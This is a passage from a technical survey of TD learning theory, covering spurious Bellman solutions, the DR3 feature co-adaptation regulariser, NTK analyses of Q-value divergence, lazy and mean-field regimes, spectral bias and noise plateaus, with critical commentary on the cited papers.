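
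Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning*, visualized this in a model with two weights. Because the semi-gradient is not the slope of a loss, they treated it as a force on the weights and added a small amount of noise. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how a probability distribution evolves under such a force. They solved it numerically on a 100-by-100 grid to find the long-run distribution of the weights. The negative logarithm of that distribution serves as an effective loss, which is low where the weights tend to stay.

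In their main example every reward is $-0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the Q-function is $\phi(s)\,\theta(a)$, with one number $\phi(s)$ per state and one weight $\theta(a)$ per action. The data are two transitions from the same state, which has $\phi = 0.1$. Action $a_1$ leads to a state with $\phi = 11/180$ and action $a_2$ to one with $\phi = 29/180$. The squared Bellman error has two global minima, both at zero:

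- $\theta = (-2.22, -4.22)$, where $a_1$ has the higher value.
- $\theta = (0.22, 2.22)$, where $a_2$ has the higher value.

No true value can be positive when every reward is negative, so the solution $(0.22, 2.22)$ is spurious. It satisfies the Bellman equation because the high value of $a_2$ raises its own target. In this region, the semi-gradient changes $\theta(a_2)$ in proportion to $0.045\,\theta(a_2) - 0.1$. A value slightly below 2.22 therefore falls and one slightly above it rises, while $\theta(a_1)$ moves towards its equilibrium, so the point is a saddle of the effective loss. $\theta(a_2)$ moves away from 2.22 because the discounted feature of the next state, 0.145, exceeds the feature of the current state, 0.1. The divergence in the example with $W = 2$ has the same cause.

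Yin and colleagues first trained with the residual gradient from $(-2, 1)$ for 25,000 steps and reached the spurious solution. When they switched to the semi-gradient, the weights moved away from that solution, the loss rose to a peak as the preferred action changed, and training settled at $(-2.22, -4.22)$. But the semi-gradient diverged when started from $(-2, 3)$. The instability that pushes the weights away from the spurious solution can therefore lead to either the good solution or divergence, depending on which side training starts from.

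Their theorem covers two weights, one transition for each of two actions and a shared negative reward. If the two current states have equal features and both solutions exist, the semi-gradient points along the line between the solutions, away from one and towards the other. They acknowledge that they have no theory for more dimensions, where their evidence comes from training runs. A two-layer network with 100 neurons, trained on the same two transitions, behaved like the two-weight model after the switch, as did a four-layer network trained on 44 transitions from a 19-state grid world. These network runs used hand-picked initial weights or a single reported random seed, so they show that such escapes can happen, but not how common they are.

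These runs also can't show that the starting point was an exact saddle. When every TD error is zero, the semi-gradient is also zero, so training should leave the network unchanged. The network must have moved away because a small remaining error grew. That is consistent with an unstable solution, but confirming this directly would require computing the eigenvalues of the update matrix at that point.

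### Comparing TD and the residual gradient in networks

*An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient* (2022) compares the two methods in deep Q-learning. When both reached a small Bellman error, TD's solutions gave better policies and were more robust to perturbations of the weights.

This is evidence that a value function with a low Bellman error can still be poor. It also counts against the idea that the residual gradient has performed poorly only because it had not reduced its loss far enough. The difference in robustness is harder to interpret because robustness, like sharpness, depends on the scale of the weights.

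Speed remains a separate reason to prefer TD on harder problems. Schnell, Guastoni and Thuerey (2025), in *Temporal Difference Learning*, consider a chain of $n$ states with a single reward at the end. The condition number of its Bellman equations, the ratio between the fastest and slowest directions of gradient descent, grows like $n^2$. They show that the non-symmetric part of TD's update matrix can speed up the slow directions. In their two-dimensional model the matrix is

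$$H = \begin{pmatrix} a & b + r \\ b - r & c \end{pmatrix},$$

where $r = 0$ corresponds to gradient descent. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.01$, the slower direction has eigenvalue 0.01. Setting $r = 0.4$ raises it to about 0.21 and lowers the larger eigenvalue from 1 to about 0.80, so errors shrink at more similar rates.

Schnell and colleagues' argument requires the symmetric part of TD's matrix to be positive definite, which excludes the cases where TD diverges. It explains how quickly TD converges but not which solution it reaches. In practice, the effects of speed and solution can still be hard to separate. A residual learner may have poor values because it is slow and stopped early, or because it trained to near-zero error but tends to reach a poor solution. Schnell and colleagues propose combining the methods by updating each weight with the sign of its residual-gradient update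 and the size of its TD update.

Not every comparison favours TD. Apart from the Cartpole result, Yin and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which a residual update improved DDPG, a deep method for continuous control, on a standard set of simulated tasks. The linear theory allows both outcomes. Its two solutions differ only in what they assign to untrained feature directions, and which solution is better depends on the rewards that follow the states in those directions.

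## What gradient noise favours near a solution

For a linear value function, the features and the starting weights determine which zero-error solution TD reaches. A deep network also learns its features, and noise in its updates can move it from one zero-error solution to another. In supervised learning, label noise causes a slow drift of this kind towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to the weights. *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) extends that analysis to TD and concludes that the drift is harmful in TD and favours solutions in which the features of consecutive state-action pairs have a large dot product. The paper uses the term "feature co-adaptation" for the growth of this dot product during training.

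### How noise moves the weights between solutions

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $Q_w(s_i,a_i)$ with respect to the weights, $g_i'$ the gradient at the next pair $(s_i',a_i')$, and $\delta_i$ the TD error of transition $i$. The analysis adds noise to the semi-gradient update:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta\sum_i \delta_i\, g_i + \eta\,\varepsilon_k ,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ has mean zero and covariance $C$. Suppose training starts at a point $w^*$ where every TD error is zero, and let $\nu_k = w_k - w^*$. A Taylor expansion to second order gives

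$$\nu_{k+1} = (I-\eta G)\,\nu_k - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla G[\nu_k,\nu_k] + \eta\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad G = \sum_i g_i\,(g_i-\gamma g_i')^\top .$$

Kumar and colleagues call $G$ the pseudo-Hessian. It plays the role that the Hessian plays in gradient descent. The term $\nabla G[\nu,\nu]$ contains the second-order changes in the update.

With $n$ transitions and many more weights, $G$ has rank at most $n$, so $Gv = 0$ for most directions $v$. Moving along these null directions leaves every TD error unchanged to first order. It can still change predictions, for example by raising $Q(s',a')$ by 1 and $Q(s,a)$ by $\gamma$. In the remaining directions, the factor $I-\eta G$ pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, as long as the non-zero eigenvalues of $G$ have positive real parts and the step is small. The noise and this pull balance, and $\nu$ then fluctuates with a covariance $S$ that satisfies

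$$S = (I-\eta G)\,S\,(I-\eta G)^\top + \eta^2 C .$$

Nothing pulls the weights back along the null directions, so even a small steady push accumulates there. The second-order term provides such a push, because it is quadratic in $\nu$ and does not average to zero. To find its average, the proof replaces $\nu\nu^\top$ by $S$. One part of the result is a combination of the vectors $g_i$, and TD's own updates correct it. The other part is a drift in the direction

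$$-\sum_i H_i\, S\,(g_i - \gamma g_i') ,$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $Q_w(s_i,a_i)$. Since $S$ is of order $\eta$, the drift is of order $\eta^2$ per step, while the ordinary correction is of order $\eta$. It matters only over many steps.

Kumar and colleagues write this drift as descent on an implicit regulariser,

$$R_{\mathrm{TD}}(w) = \sum_i g_i^\top S\, g_i \;-\; \gamma \sum_i \bar g_i'^{\,\top} S\, g_i ,$$

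where the bar means that differentiation treats $g_i'$ as a constant, as the semi-gradient does with the target. Their theorem gives two conditions under which $w^*$ is stable. No eigenvalue of $G$ may have a negative real part, or a zero real part with a non-zero imaginary part. Along the null directions, $w^*$ must also be a stationary point of $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$.

The first sum should be multiplied by one half, because differentiating a squared length produces a factor of two. In supervised learning this would only change the strength of the regulariser, but here it doubles the weight of the second sum relative to the first, compared with the published formula.

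### Why out-of-sample actions matter

If $S$ is the identity matrix, the published regulariser becomes

$$R = \sum_i \|g_i\|^2 - \gamma\sum_i g_i\cdot g_i' .$$

The first sum is the supervised regulariser for label noise. The second has a minus sign, so similar gradients at consecutive pairs lower $R$. The gradient of $Q$ with respect to the output weights is the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, so for those weights the second sum contains the dot products $\phi(s,a)\cdot\phi(s',a')$.

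When the next pairs also appear in the dataset, the first sum limits the second. Suppose the next pairs are the dataset pairs in a different order. A dot product is never larger than the average of the two squared lengths, so

$$R \ge (1-\gamma)\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 .$$

Lowering $R$ then mainly makes the gradients smaller, as in supervised learning. This no longer holds when an action is out-of-sample, because its gradient appears only in the second sum.

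For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let the current pair have features $(1,0)$. The table gives $R$ for the output weights. In the last column, the dataset also contains a transition from the next pair back to the current one.

| Features of next pair | $R$, next pair out-of-sample | $R$, next pair in dataset |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 2 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $(2,0)$ | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| $(10,0)$ | −8 | 83 |

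Alignment lowers $R$ in both columns. Making the next features longer lowers it without limit only in the out-of-sample column.

However, the negative entries are not stable solutions. In its simple form, $R$ equals the trace of $G$, which is the sum of the real parts of $G$'s eigenvalues. The theorem's first condition rules out a negative sum. The drift also treats the next features as constant, so it can lengthen them only through weights that both pairs share.

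In supervised learning, a smaller trace at a zero-error solution means a flatter minimum. In TD, it can also mean that the updates are barely able to return the parameters to the solution. Kumar and colleagues prove that linear TD does not converge if $\gamma\sum \phi\cdot\phi' \ge \sum\|\phi\|^2$. The earlier diverging example, with features $(0.5,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and $\gamma=0.8$, meets this condition because $0.8\times0.5 = 0.4$ exceeds $0.25$.

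### Dot products during offline training

To look for co-adaptation, Kumar and colleagues trained Q-networks on a uniform 1% sample of the experience that a DQN agent, the standard deep Q-learning agent, had stored while learning two Atari games. They compared four ways of computing the targets:

- Supervised regression fits the observed returns without bootstrapping.
- Offline SARSA bootstraps from the action that the agent actually took next.
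- TD learning evaluates the same data-collecting policy, but uses next actions sampled from that policy, which may not be in the dataset.
- Q-learning bootstraps from the action with the highest estimated value.

The dot products levelled off at low values for supervised regression and offline SARSA. For TD learning and Q-learning they kept rising, even while the average Q-value stayed roughly constant. TD learning eventually became unstable and produced incorrect values. A smaller experiment used 256 transitions from each of two grid-world mazes and a policy that chose the best action 70% of the time. There, the dot products of TD learning and SARSA initially rose together, but only TD learning's kept growing quickly.

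Offline SARSA and TD learning estimate the same value function, so the comparison isolates the choice of next action well. It shows that bootstrapping alone is not enough to produce co-adaptation. The $(1-\gamma)$ bound may not explain the difference, however. A uniform 1% sample of single transitions would rarely contain both a state-action pair and its successor. If Kumar and colleagues sampled the Atari data this way, most of SARSA's next pairs were never training inputs, and the bound would not cover them either.

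In another experiment, DQN and CQL started from a good checkpoint with small dot products. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions outside the dataset. Performance fell immediately and the dot products rose, although the training losses were generally small. On the game Asterix, CQL's score fell from about 5,000 to about 2,000 within 100 iterations. With an added penalty on the dot products, it fell only to about 4,300.

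These runs show that the good checkpoint was not stable under further training. But a drift of order $\eta^2$ should be slow, so ordinary TD updates are at least as likely as accumulated noise to have caused the immediate fall. The theorem also requires a zero-error solution, and a small loss does not establish that the checkpoint was one.

The role of the target network is also unexplained. In a maze experiment, refreshing the targets every 10 updates instead of every 5 lowered the dot products, but much longer delays raised them again. With CQL, the longest delay tested, 500 updates, gave the highest dot products. The theorem does not include a target network, so it cannot be used to predict these effects.

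The dot product is an imperfect measure of co-adaptation because it depends on the length of the features as well as their direction. On Atari, the cosine similarity of consecutive features was close to 1 and did not indicate which runs would deteriorate. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, cosine similarity fell while the dot products rose. Much of the measured co-adaptation may therefore be growth in feature length. Like sharpness, the dot product can be changed by rescaling the network in a way that leaves its predictions the same. For example, multiplying all features by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 raises every dot product a hundredfold.

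### The explicit penalty

The practical method, also called DR3, adds $c_0\sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)\cdot\phi(s_i',a_i')$ to the loss of an existing algorithm, where $c_0$ sets the strength of the added term. Kumar and colleagues tested it with CQL and with REM, which trains 200 value outputs on random mixtures of their predictions. They tuned $c_0$ on five Atari games, then evaluated the method on 17 games, including those five, with five runs per game.

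The table shows scores averaged over the whole of training. A random agent scores 0, and the average play in the DQN data scores 100. The figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the runs.

| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| 5% sample | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% collected | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

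The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the six comparisons, but the gains varied across games. With the penalty, CQL's final score on Demon Attack fell from 1,970 to 386 on the 1% sample and rose from 4,056 to 8,517 on the 5% sample.

The antmaze tasks put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and reward it only for reaching the goal. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL for 3 million steps at three times the usual learning rate, which amounts to about nine times its default training. Over three runs, the penalty raised the average score from 16 to 71 in one medium-sized maze, and from almost 0 to 26 and 28 on the two large-maze datasets. In the easiest maze, the score rose only from 87 to 90. Because training was so long, these results mainly measure how well the penalty keeps performance from deteriorating.

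The details of the penalty had little effect. The theory treats the next features as constant, but the practical penalty also differentiates through them. With REM on the 5% data, the version closer to the theory scored 55.5 instead of 60.2, still far above the 25.9 scored without a penalty. Another version, which used the covariance $S$ that label noise would produce, performed about as well as the simple penalty on four of five games. It took about eight days to train on one graphics card.

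### Does noise cause the co-adaptation?

These gains do not confirm that noise causes co-adaptation, because the penalty lowers dot products regardless of what raised them, and large dot products can stop TD from converging even without noise. Testing the theory requires examining the step from noise to the regulariser, which depends heavily on the covariance $S$.

Take a single transition with noise on its target, the kind of noise that the supervised theory studies. For small steps, the equation for $S$ gives

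$$S = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\frac{g\,g^\top}{g\cdot(g-\gamma g')}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S\,(g-\gamma g') = \frac{\eta}{2}\, g .$$

The next gradient $g'$ has cancelled out of this expression. Suppose $g = (1,0)$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If $g'$ changes from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, the pull $g\cdot(g-\gamma g')$ falls from 1 to 0.1. The weaker pull lets the noise build up to ten times the variance, which exactly offsets the smaller difference between the gradients. The drift is therefore the supervised one, towards a smaller $\|g\|^2$, and does not favour similar features. The next gradient affects only which directions count as null directions.

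With several transitions, an additional term can remain. For any two recorded pairs, this term raises the overlap of their gradients through one pair and lowers it through the other, so it does not reward similarity either. The co-adaptation term in the simple regulariser therefore comes from fixing $S$ at the identity. In the example, keeping $S$ fixed would require noise that weakens in step with the pull. Kumar and colleagues describe their noise model as a modelling choice. Their label-noise experiment shows that a penalty derived from this model is useful, but does not measure the drift that such noise would cause.

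The source of the noise also poses a difficulty, because random mini-batches add none at $w^*$, where every update is zero, and the noise from random next states varies with the value estimates. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, object that losses in practical reinforcement learning are mostly not near zero.

The theorem also assumes that $G$, $\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$ and the noise covariance have roughly aligned eigenvectors and comparable eigenvalues. In supervised learning with label noise, the three matrices are the same up to scale at a zero-error solution, so the assumption holds. In TD, co-adaptation can violate it. In the single-transition example, making the gradients equal reduces the non-zero eigenvalue of $G$ from 1 to 0.1, while that of $gg^\top$ stays at 1. The constants in the proof grow without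 limit as the eigenvalue of $G$ approaches zero, so the theorem is weakest where co-adaptation matters most.

Even where its assumptions hold, the result only describes what happens near a given solution. Unlike Damian and colleagues' theorem for supervised learning, it does not cover how training gets there. A stationary point of $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ also need not be a minimum, since it can be a maximum or a saddle. For a linear value function, the gradients are the fixed features, so $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ is constant. Noise of this kind then causes no drift and does not affect the linear results on starting weights and row spaces.

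Rudoler and colleagues test an estimated regulariser more directly. They remove the training feature that is thought to cause the bias, add the regulariser explicitly, and compare the resulting weights with the original ones. For TD, a researcher could train with and without controlled target noise and check whether $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ accounts for the difference. The comparison would have to start from the semi-gradient. If dot products rise just as fast without noise, something other than noise is causing the rise. Estimates of the regulariser, however, become unstable when candidate penalties have nearly parallel gradients, which is likely for the two sums in $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ once consecutive features are similar.

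### Divergence through generalisation

Yue and colleagues explain the divergence of offline Q-values without any noise. Their account uses the neural tangent kernel, $k(x,x') = \nabla Q(x)\cdot\nabla Q(x')$, which measures how much an update at one state-action pair changes the prediction at another. If the greedy next actions stay the same and the step size is very small, the vector $u$ of TD errors evolves as

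$$u_{t+1} = (I+\eta A)\,u_t, \qquad A = \gamma K(X^*,X) - K(X,X),$$

where $X$ contains the dataset pairs, $X^*$ the next states with their greedy actions, and $K$ the kernel values between them. If $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the errors grow. For one transition this means $\gamma\, g'\cdot g > \|g\|^2$, so an update raises the discounted target by more than the prediction. The TD error grows and causes a still larger update, a process that they call self-excitation.

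$A$ and $-G$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so self-excitation violates the first condition in Kumar and colleagues' theorem. Their regulariser concerns the null directions that remain when that condition holds. The kernel account covers the case where it fails. Larger dot products between consecutive gradients, whatever their cause, reduce the trace of $G$ and bring training closer to self-excitation.

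The kernel theory predicts how fast training diverges. Yue and colleagues assume that, late in training, the greedy actions settle and the kernel changes only in scale. Under this assumption, the error of a diverging network with $L$ layers and plain gradient descent grows in proportion to $(1-c\,t)^{-L/(2L-2)}$ for some constant $c$, so it becomes infinite after a finite number of steps. In a toy problem with 100 state-action pairs and no rewards, they fitted this curve to steps 450 to 500 of a two-layer network's training. The fit predicted a collapse at step 605, and the network produced invalid numbers at that step. With the Adam optimiser, the theory predicts that values grow like $t^L$, and three-layer networks on robot-control data showed cubic growth.

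In those networks, the greedy actions moved to the edge of the allowed range. Without normalisation, a ReLU network is nearly linear far from its data, so the kernel between a dataset pair and a distant pair keeps growing with distance. In a two-dimensional example, changing the prediction at $(0.1,0.2)$ changed the prediction at $(4,4)$ by about 4.5 times as much. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, keeps the kernel bounded. When Yue and colleagues trained CQL on only 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, adding layer normalisation raised the total score from about 50 to 300.

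They also tried the DR3 penalty in Diffusion-QL, an offline method with a more flexible policy model, and found no substantive benefit after an extensive search over the penalty's strength. Layer normalisation raised Diffusion-QL's average antmaze score from 29.6 to 73.1. This suggests that actions far from the data can cause divergence that a penalty on last-layer dot products does not prevent. The finding is consistent with the earlier CQL results, because CQL already lowers the values of actions outside the data.

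The two accounts also explain different observations. Self-excitation explains exploding values, but it doesn't directly explain why dot products rise while the average Q-value stays constant. Yue and colleagues leave target-network averaging out of their theory and do not know why the greedy actions and the kernel settle. Their analysis doesn't extend to online learning, where new data keep changing the kernel.

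### More recent work on feature similarity

*Less is More* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar co-adaptation term without assuming a particular noise covariance. It considers small random shifts to the current and next inputs and computes the resulting variance of the TD error. To first order, this variance has a term for the sensitivity of each prediction, minus a term for the covariance between the two sensitivities, so minimising it favours larger covariance across a transition.

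This supports the intuition behind DR3, since two predictions that move together leave the TD error nearly unchanged. But training does not apply the hypothetical shifts, so the derivation does not show that training updates follow these terms. The reported correlations only partly fit the account. Runs with less covariance performed better, as expected. Runs with greater sensitivity also performed better, although by the same argument training reduces sensitivity and this reduction is beneficial.

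Qiao and colleagues limit the covariance by grouping transitions with similar gradients, drawing each batch from a single group and adding a penalty. On locomotion datasets cut to 10,000 transitions each, their method averaged 75.7, against 57.2 for the best competing algorithm. Adding DR3 or layer normalisation to CQL and to TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the dataset's actions, gave only moderate or task-dependent gains. So the benefit of the DR3 penalty seems to depend considerably on the algorithm and the data.

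Bootstrapping sometimes helps a network learn useful features. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves, for a two-layer ReLU network, that an informative TD update increases the alignment between the hidden features and a quadratic signal in the Bellman target. The result holds under explicit conditions on data collection, replay sampling and network width. In a specialised construction, even imperfect estimates of later values provide useful training signals for earlier stages that have no reward. The generalisation between successive states that can make TD unstable is therefore compatible with useful feature learning.

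## Theories of the whole training run of a value network

The noise analysis behind DR3 starts at a solution, while other theories cover a value network's training from its initial weights. These theories can establish convergence, meaning that training settles with bounded error, or selection, meaning which of several equally good value functions it reaches. Most theorems about neural TD concern convergence. They usually assume that the data follow the evaluated policy's stationary distribution, which is how often the policy visits each state in the long run. With such complete data, only one function satisfies the Bellman equation on the visited states, so there is little left to select.

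### Very wide networks and fixed kernels

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, study a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

$$Q(x;W) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i \max(0,\, w_i^\top x),$$

where $x$ is a unit vector that encodes a state and an action. The output weights $b_i$ are random signs that stay fixed, and TD trains only the $w_i$. If the weights as a whole move a distance of at most $B$, a typical $w_i$ moves by only about $B/\sqrt m$. In a very wide network, few units therefore switch on or off for a given input. While the set of active units stays the same, $Q$ is linear in the weights. Training is then almost the same as linear TD with the initial gradients as fixed features. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

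The neural tangent kernel is also fixed in this regime. For the network above with infinitely many units, it is

$$k(x,x') = \frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}\,\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. An update that raises the value at one input by 1 raises the value of an input $60^\circ$ away by one third. It leaves an input at $90^\circ$ unchanged and lowers one at $120^\circ$ by one sixth. The architecture fixes this pattern before training begins, and the rewards do not alter it.

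Cai and colleagues prove that, for a suitable step size and $T$ sampled updates, the expected squared distance to the fixed point of the linearised problem is at most

$$\frac{16\,(B^2+\sigma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T} + O\!\left(B^3m^{-1/2}+B^{5/2}m^{-1/4}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the updates. The distance from that fixed point to the true Q-function is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest distance that the linearised network can achieve. The bound is very loose. With $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it takes about 26 billion updates to bring the first term below 0.01, even if $\sigma^2$ is negligible. The theorem also covers a modified algorithm, which pulls the weights back whenever they move further than $B$ from their starting point and returns the average of the weights over the run.

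Agazzi and Lu (2019) prove convergence without either modification in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*. They multiply the model's output by a factor $\alpha$ and scale the updates to match. When $\alpha$ is large, small weight changes are enough to fit the values, so the gradients barely change. With a finite number of states and more weights than states, the value error shrinks exponentially to zero if the initial gradients are linearly independent and the initial outputs are small enough. The weights move a distance of order $1/\alpha$. With too few weights, training converges to a local fixed point instead. The result applies to the weights at the end of training (last-iterate convergence).

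They also applied the scaling to a classic example of TD divergence, a one-weight model whose possible value functions form a spiral along which TD moves outwards. TD diverged with $\alpha = 1$ and converged to a local fixed point with $\alpha = 100$. Common random initialisations of a network with $N$ hidden units correspond to $\alpha = \sqrt N$, so a seemingly minor choice of scale can affect stability.

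### Which solution the kernel selects

Selection matters more for a finite dataset that lacks some next actions. If the initial function is zero, every TD update adds multiples of the kernel centred on the recorded inputs. Requiring zero TD error then determines the function:

$$f_{\mathrm{TD}}(x) = k(x,X)\,\big[K(X,X)-\gamma K(X',X)\big]^{-1} R .$$

Here $X$ contains the recorded inputs, $X'$ the next inputs and $R$ the rewards. The formula is the earlier linear one for $w_{\mathrm{TD}}$, with the network's initial gradients as features. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary kernel regression on the rewards. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) gives its solution for infinitely wide networks.

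As in the linear case, the TD solution has the smallest norm among functions with the same fitted values, but not necessarily among all functions with zero TD error. Training converges to this solution only if the eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets have positive real parts. Sampling from the evaluated policy's stationary distribution provides the stability that the convergence proofs need, but an arbitrary offline dataset does not.

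Unit-length inputs also rule out one source of instability. The kernel between two such inputs never exceeds the kernel of an input with itself, so an update on one transition cannot raise the discounted target by more than it raises the prediction. Yue and colleagues found that self-excitation was strongest for actions far outside the data, whose input vectors were much longer.

A random initial function $f_0$ adds to the solution. With $\delta_0 = R + \gamma f_0(X') - f_0(X)$ as the initial TD errors, the kernel solution becomes

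$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x,X)\,\big[K(X,X)-\gamma K(X',X)\big]^{-1}\delta_0 .$$

Zanger and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a chain of states and a table of values. The data contain only action $a$, but the policy under evaluation chooses $b$ in the third state. Training never changes the random initial value of $b$ there. With $\gamma = 0.7$, an error of 1 in that value becomes 0.7 in the second state and 0.49 in the first, even though every recorded transition has zero TD error.

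The kernel also affects accuracy when data are plentiful. Berthier, Kobeissi and Bach, in *A Non-asymptotic Analysis of Non-parametric Temporal-Difference Learning*, add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ to kernel TD. They assume data from the evaluated policy and a kernel flexible enough to approximate any square-integrable function. The squared error of the regularised fixed point is then at most a constant times

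$$\frac{\lambda^{\theta+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad -1<\theta\le 1 ,$$

where $\theta$ measures how smooth the true value function is relative to the kernel. With $\theta = 1$, halving $\lambda$ divides the bound by four. With $\theta = -0.9$ it lowers the bound by only about 7%. At $\gamma = 0$, this reduces to a known bound for ridge regression, which makes it one of the closest matches between supervised and TD theory.

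*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) shows that a fixed kernel can describe training on changing data in deterministic environments. It computes the function that an infinitely wide network reaches after a given sequence of data batches, with the Q-learning targets frozen while the network trains. The order of the batches affects the result. Suppose inputs A and B both have target 1, each has a kernel value of 1 with itself, and the kernel between them is 0.5. If the network starts at zero and trains on A until it fits, and then on B, its output is 1.25 at A and 1 at B. Training in the reverse order swaps these values. Repeated passes over both inputs would remove the difference, but an online agent may discard the old data first. The formula does not predict which batches an agent will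 collect.

### Slow learning of rapidly varying values

Even when the kernel allows an exact fit, some parts of a value function take much longer to learn than others. In regression with a fixed kernel, gradient descent shrinks the error along the kernel's $i$-th eigenvector in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue, so if an eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, shrinking the error by the same factor takes 100 times as much training. Ordinary ReLU networks have small eigenvalues for rapidly varying functions and therefore learn them slowly, which is known as spectral bias.

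In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) argue that this matters for reinforcement learning because value functions can vary rapidly even in simple environments. Their example has a state between 0 and 1, a reward equal to the state, and two actions whose effects are random piecewise-linear functions with ten kinks. A four-layer network trained on 2,000 transitions for 400 epochs clearly underfitted the optimal Q-function. It also underfitted when trained directly on the correct Q-values, and so did a 12-layer network. Extending the original network's training to 2,000 epochs gave a good fit.

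The underfitting in this example therefore did not require bootstrapping, and adding capacity did not fix it. A longer planning horizon still made the task harder. In a variant with a smooth sinusoidal reward, longer horizons and larger discount factors put more of the optimal value function into high frequencies. Each application of the Bellman equation combines the kinks in the dynamics with those already in the value function.

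Yang and colleagues describe the slowdown at high frequencies as exponential, but the eigenvalue bound they cite for inputs on a sphere is a power law, of order $k^{-d-1}$ at frequency $k$ in $d$ dimensions. Under that bound, doubling the frequency multiplies the training time by at most about $2^{d+1}$.

These rates apply to fixed labels, and bootstrapping can reverse their order. Suppose the states form a ring, and both the kernel and the transition probabilities depend only on the distance between states. Each Fourier component of the error then evolves separately. If the average of a component over the next states is $p$ times its current value, TD corrects it at a rate proportional to

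$$\lambda\,(1-\gamma p).$$

A constant error has $p = 1$, because the target shifts with the prediction. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, its rate is 0.01. A rapidly varying component with $\lambda = 0.05$ that averages to zero over the next states has a rate of 0.05, so TD corrects it five times as fast as the constant error. Regression would correct the constant error 20 times as fast as the rapidly varying component. Spectral bias in TD therefore depends on the environment's transitions as well as the network.

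To counter the bias, Yang and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with sine functions of adjustable frequency. This network fitted the toy problem in 400 epochs. On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run, it needed one sixth as many updates per step of experience to match an ordinary network. Without target networks, ordinary networks failed on all eight control tasks, while the modified ones lost little performance on seven. But the change also makes the kernel more local, which reduces interference between states, so the control results don't show how much of the improvement came from faster fitting and how much from better stability.

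In the toy problem, the modified network had a large constant error when it used a target network, and the error disappeared when Yang and colleagues removed the target network. Slow bootstrapping is a likely explanation. If training fits each set of targets fully, each refresh of the target network multiplies a constant error by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error takes 69 refreshes to halve.

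### Plateaus caused by semi-gradient noise

With sampled data, a small enough eigenvalue is not the only obstacle. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, derive the typical learning curve of TD with fixed features and fresh batches of experience. They find that the value error stops falling at a level of order

$$\frac{\eta\gamma^2}{B},$$

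where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ now stands for the batch size. In the corresponding supervised problem, where $\gamma = 0$ and the features can represent the target, there is no such plateau.

The reason lies in the TD error at the correct value function. When the reward depends only on the current state, this error is

$$\delta = \gamma\big(V(s') - \mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s]\big).$$

At the solution, the updates average to zero, but individual transitions keep changing the weights unless the next state is predictable. In one dimension, the variance of the weight settles at about $\eta q/(2aB)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ is the batch size, $a$ is the strength of the pull towards the solution, and $q$ is the variance of an update from a single example. Doubling the batch size or halving the step size halves the variance of the weight.

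Gradually reducing the step size removes the plateau, but learning is slow if the step size falls slowly. If the step size falls in proportion to $n^{-0.2}$, the error eventually falls at the same rate, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps. Bordelon and colleagues assume large batches and many, approximately Gaussian features, but their predictions also matched small simulations with a batch size of 1. On Mountain Car, a standard control task, the plateau changed with step size and batch size as predicted.

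The same theory can be used to rank tasks by how much of the solution lies along quickly learned eigenvectors of $\Sigma - \gamma\Sigma_+$. Here $\Sigma$ is the average product of the current features with themselves, and $\Sigma_+$ is the average product of the current and next features. This generalizes the ring calculation. In a two-dimensional navigation task, more of the solution lay along quickly learned eigenvectors with a dense reward than with a sparse one, and TD learned the values for the dense reward sooner.

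The noise in this model limits accuracy but does not change which solution TD approaches, because the features are fixed and the weights fluctuate around a single solution. A nonlinear network could drift from one solution to another, but describing that requires a theory in which the features change during training.

### Convergence when the features move

Mean-field theory allows such movement. A mean-field network averages the outputs of its hidden units, $V(s) = \frac1N\sum_i \phi(s;\theta_i)$. The factor $1/N$ is smaller than the $1/\sqrt N$ of the lazy regime, so individual units must move substantially before the output changes much. As $N$ goes to infinity, a probability distribution $q$ over the weights of a single unit describes the whole network.

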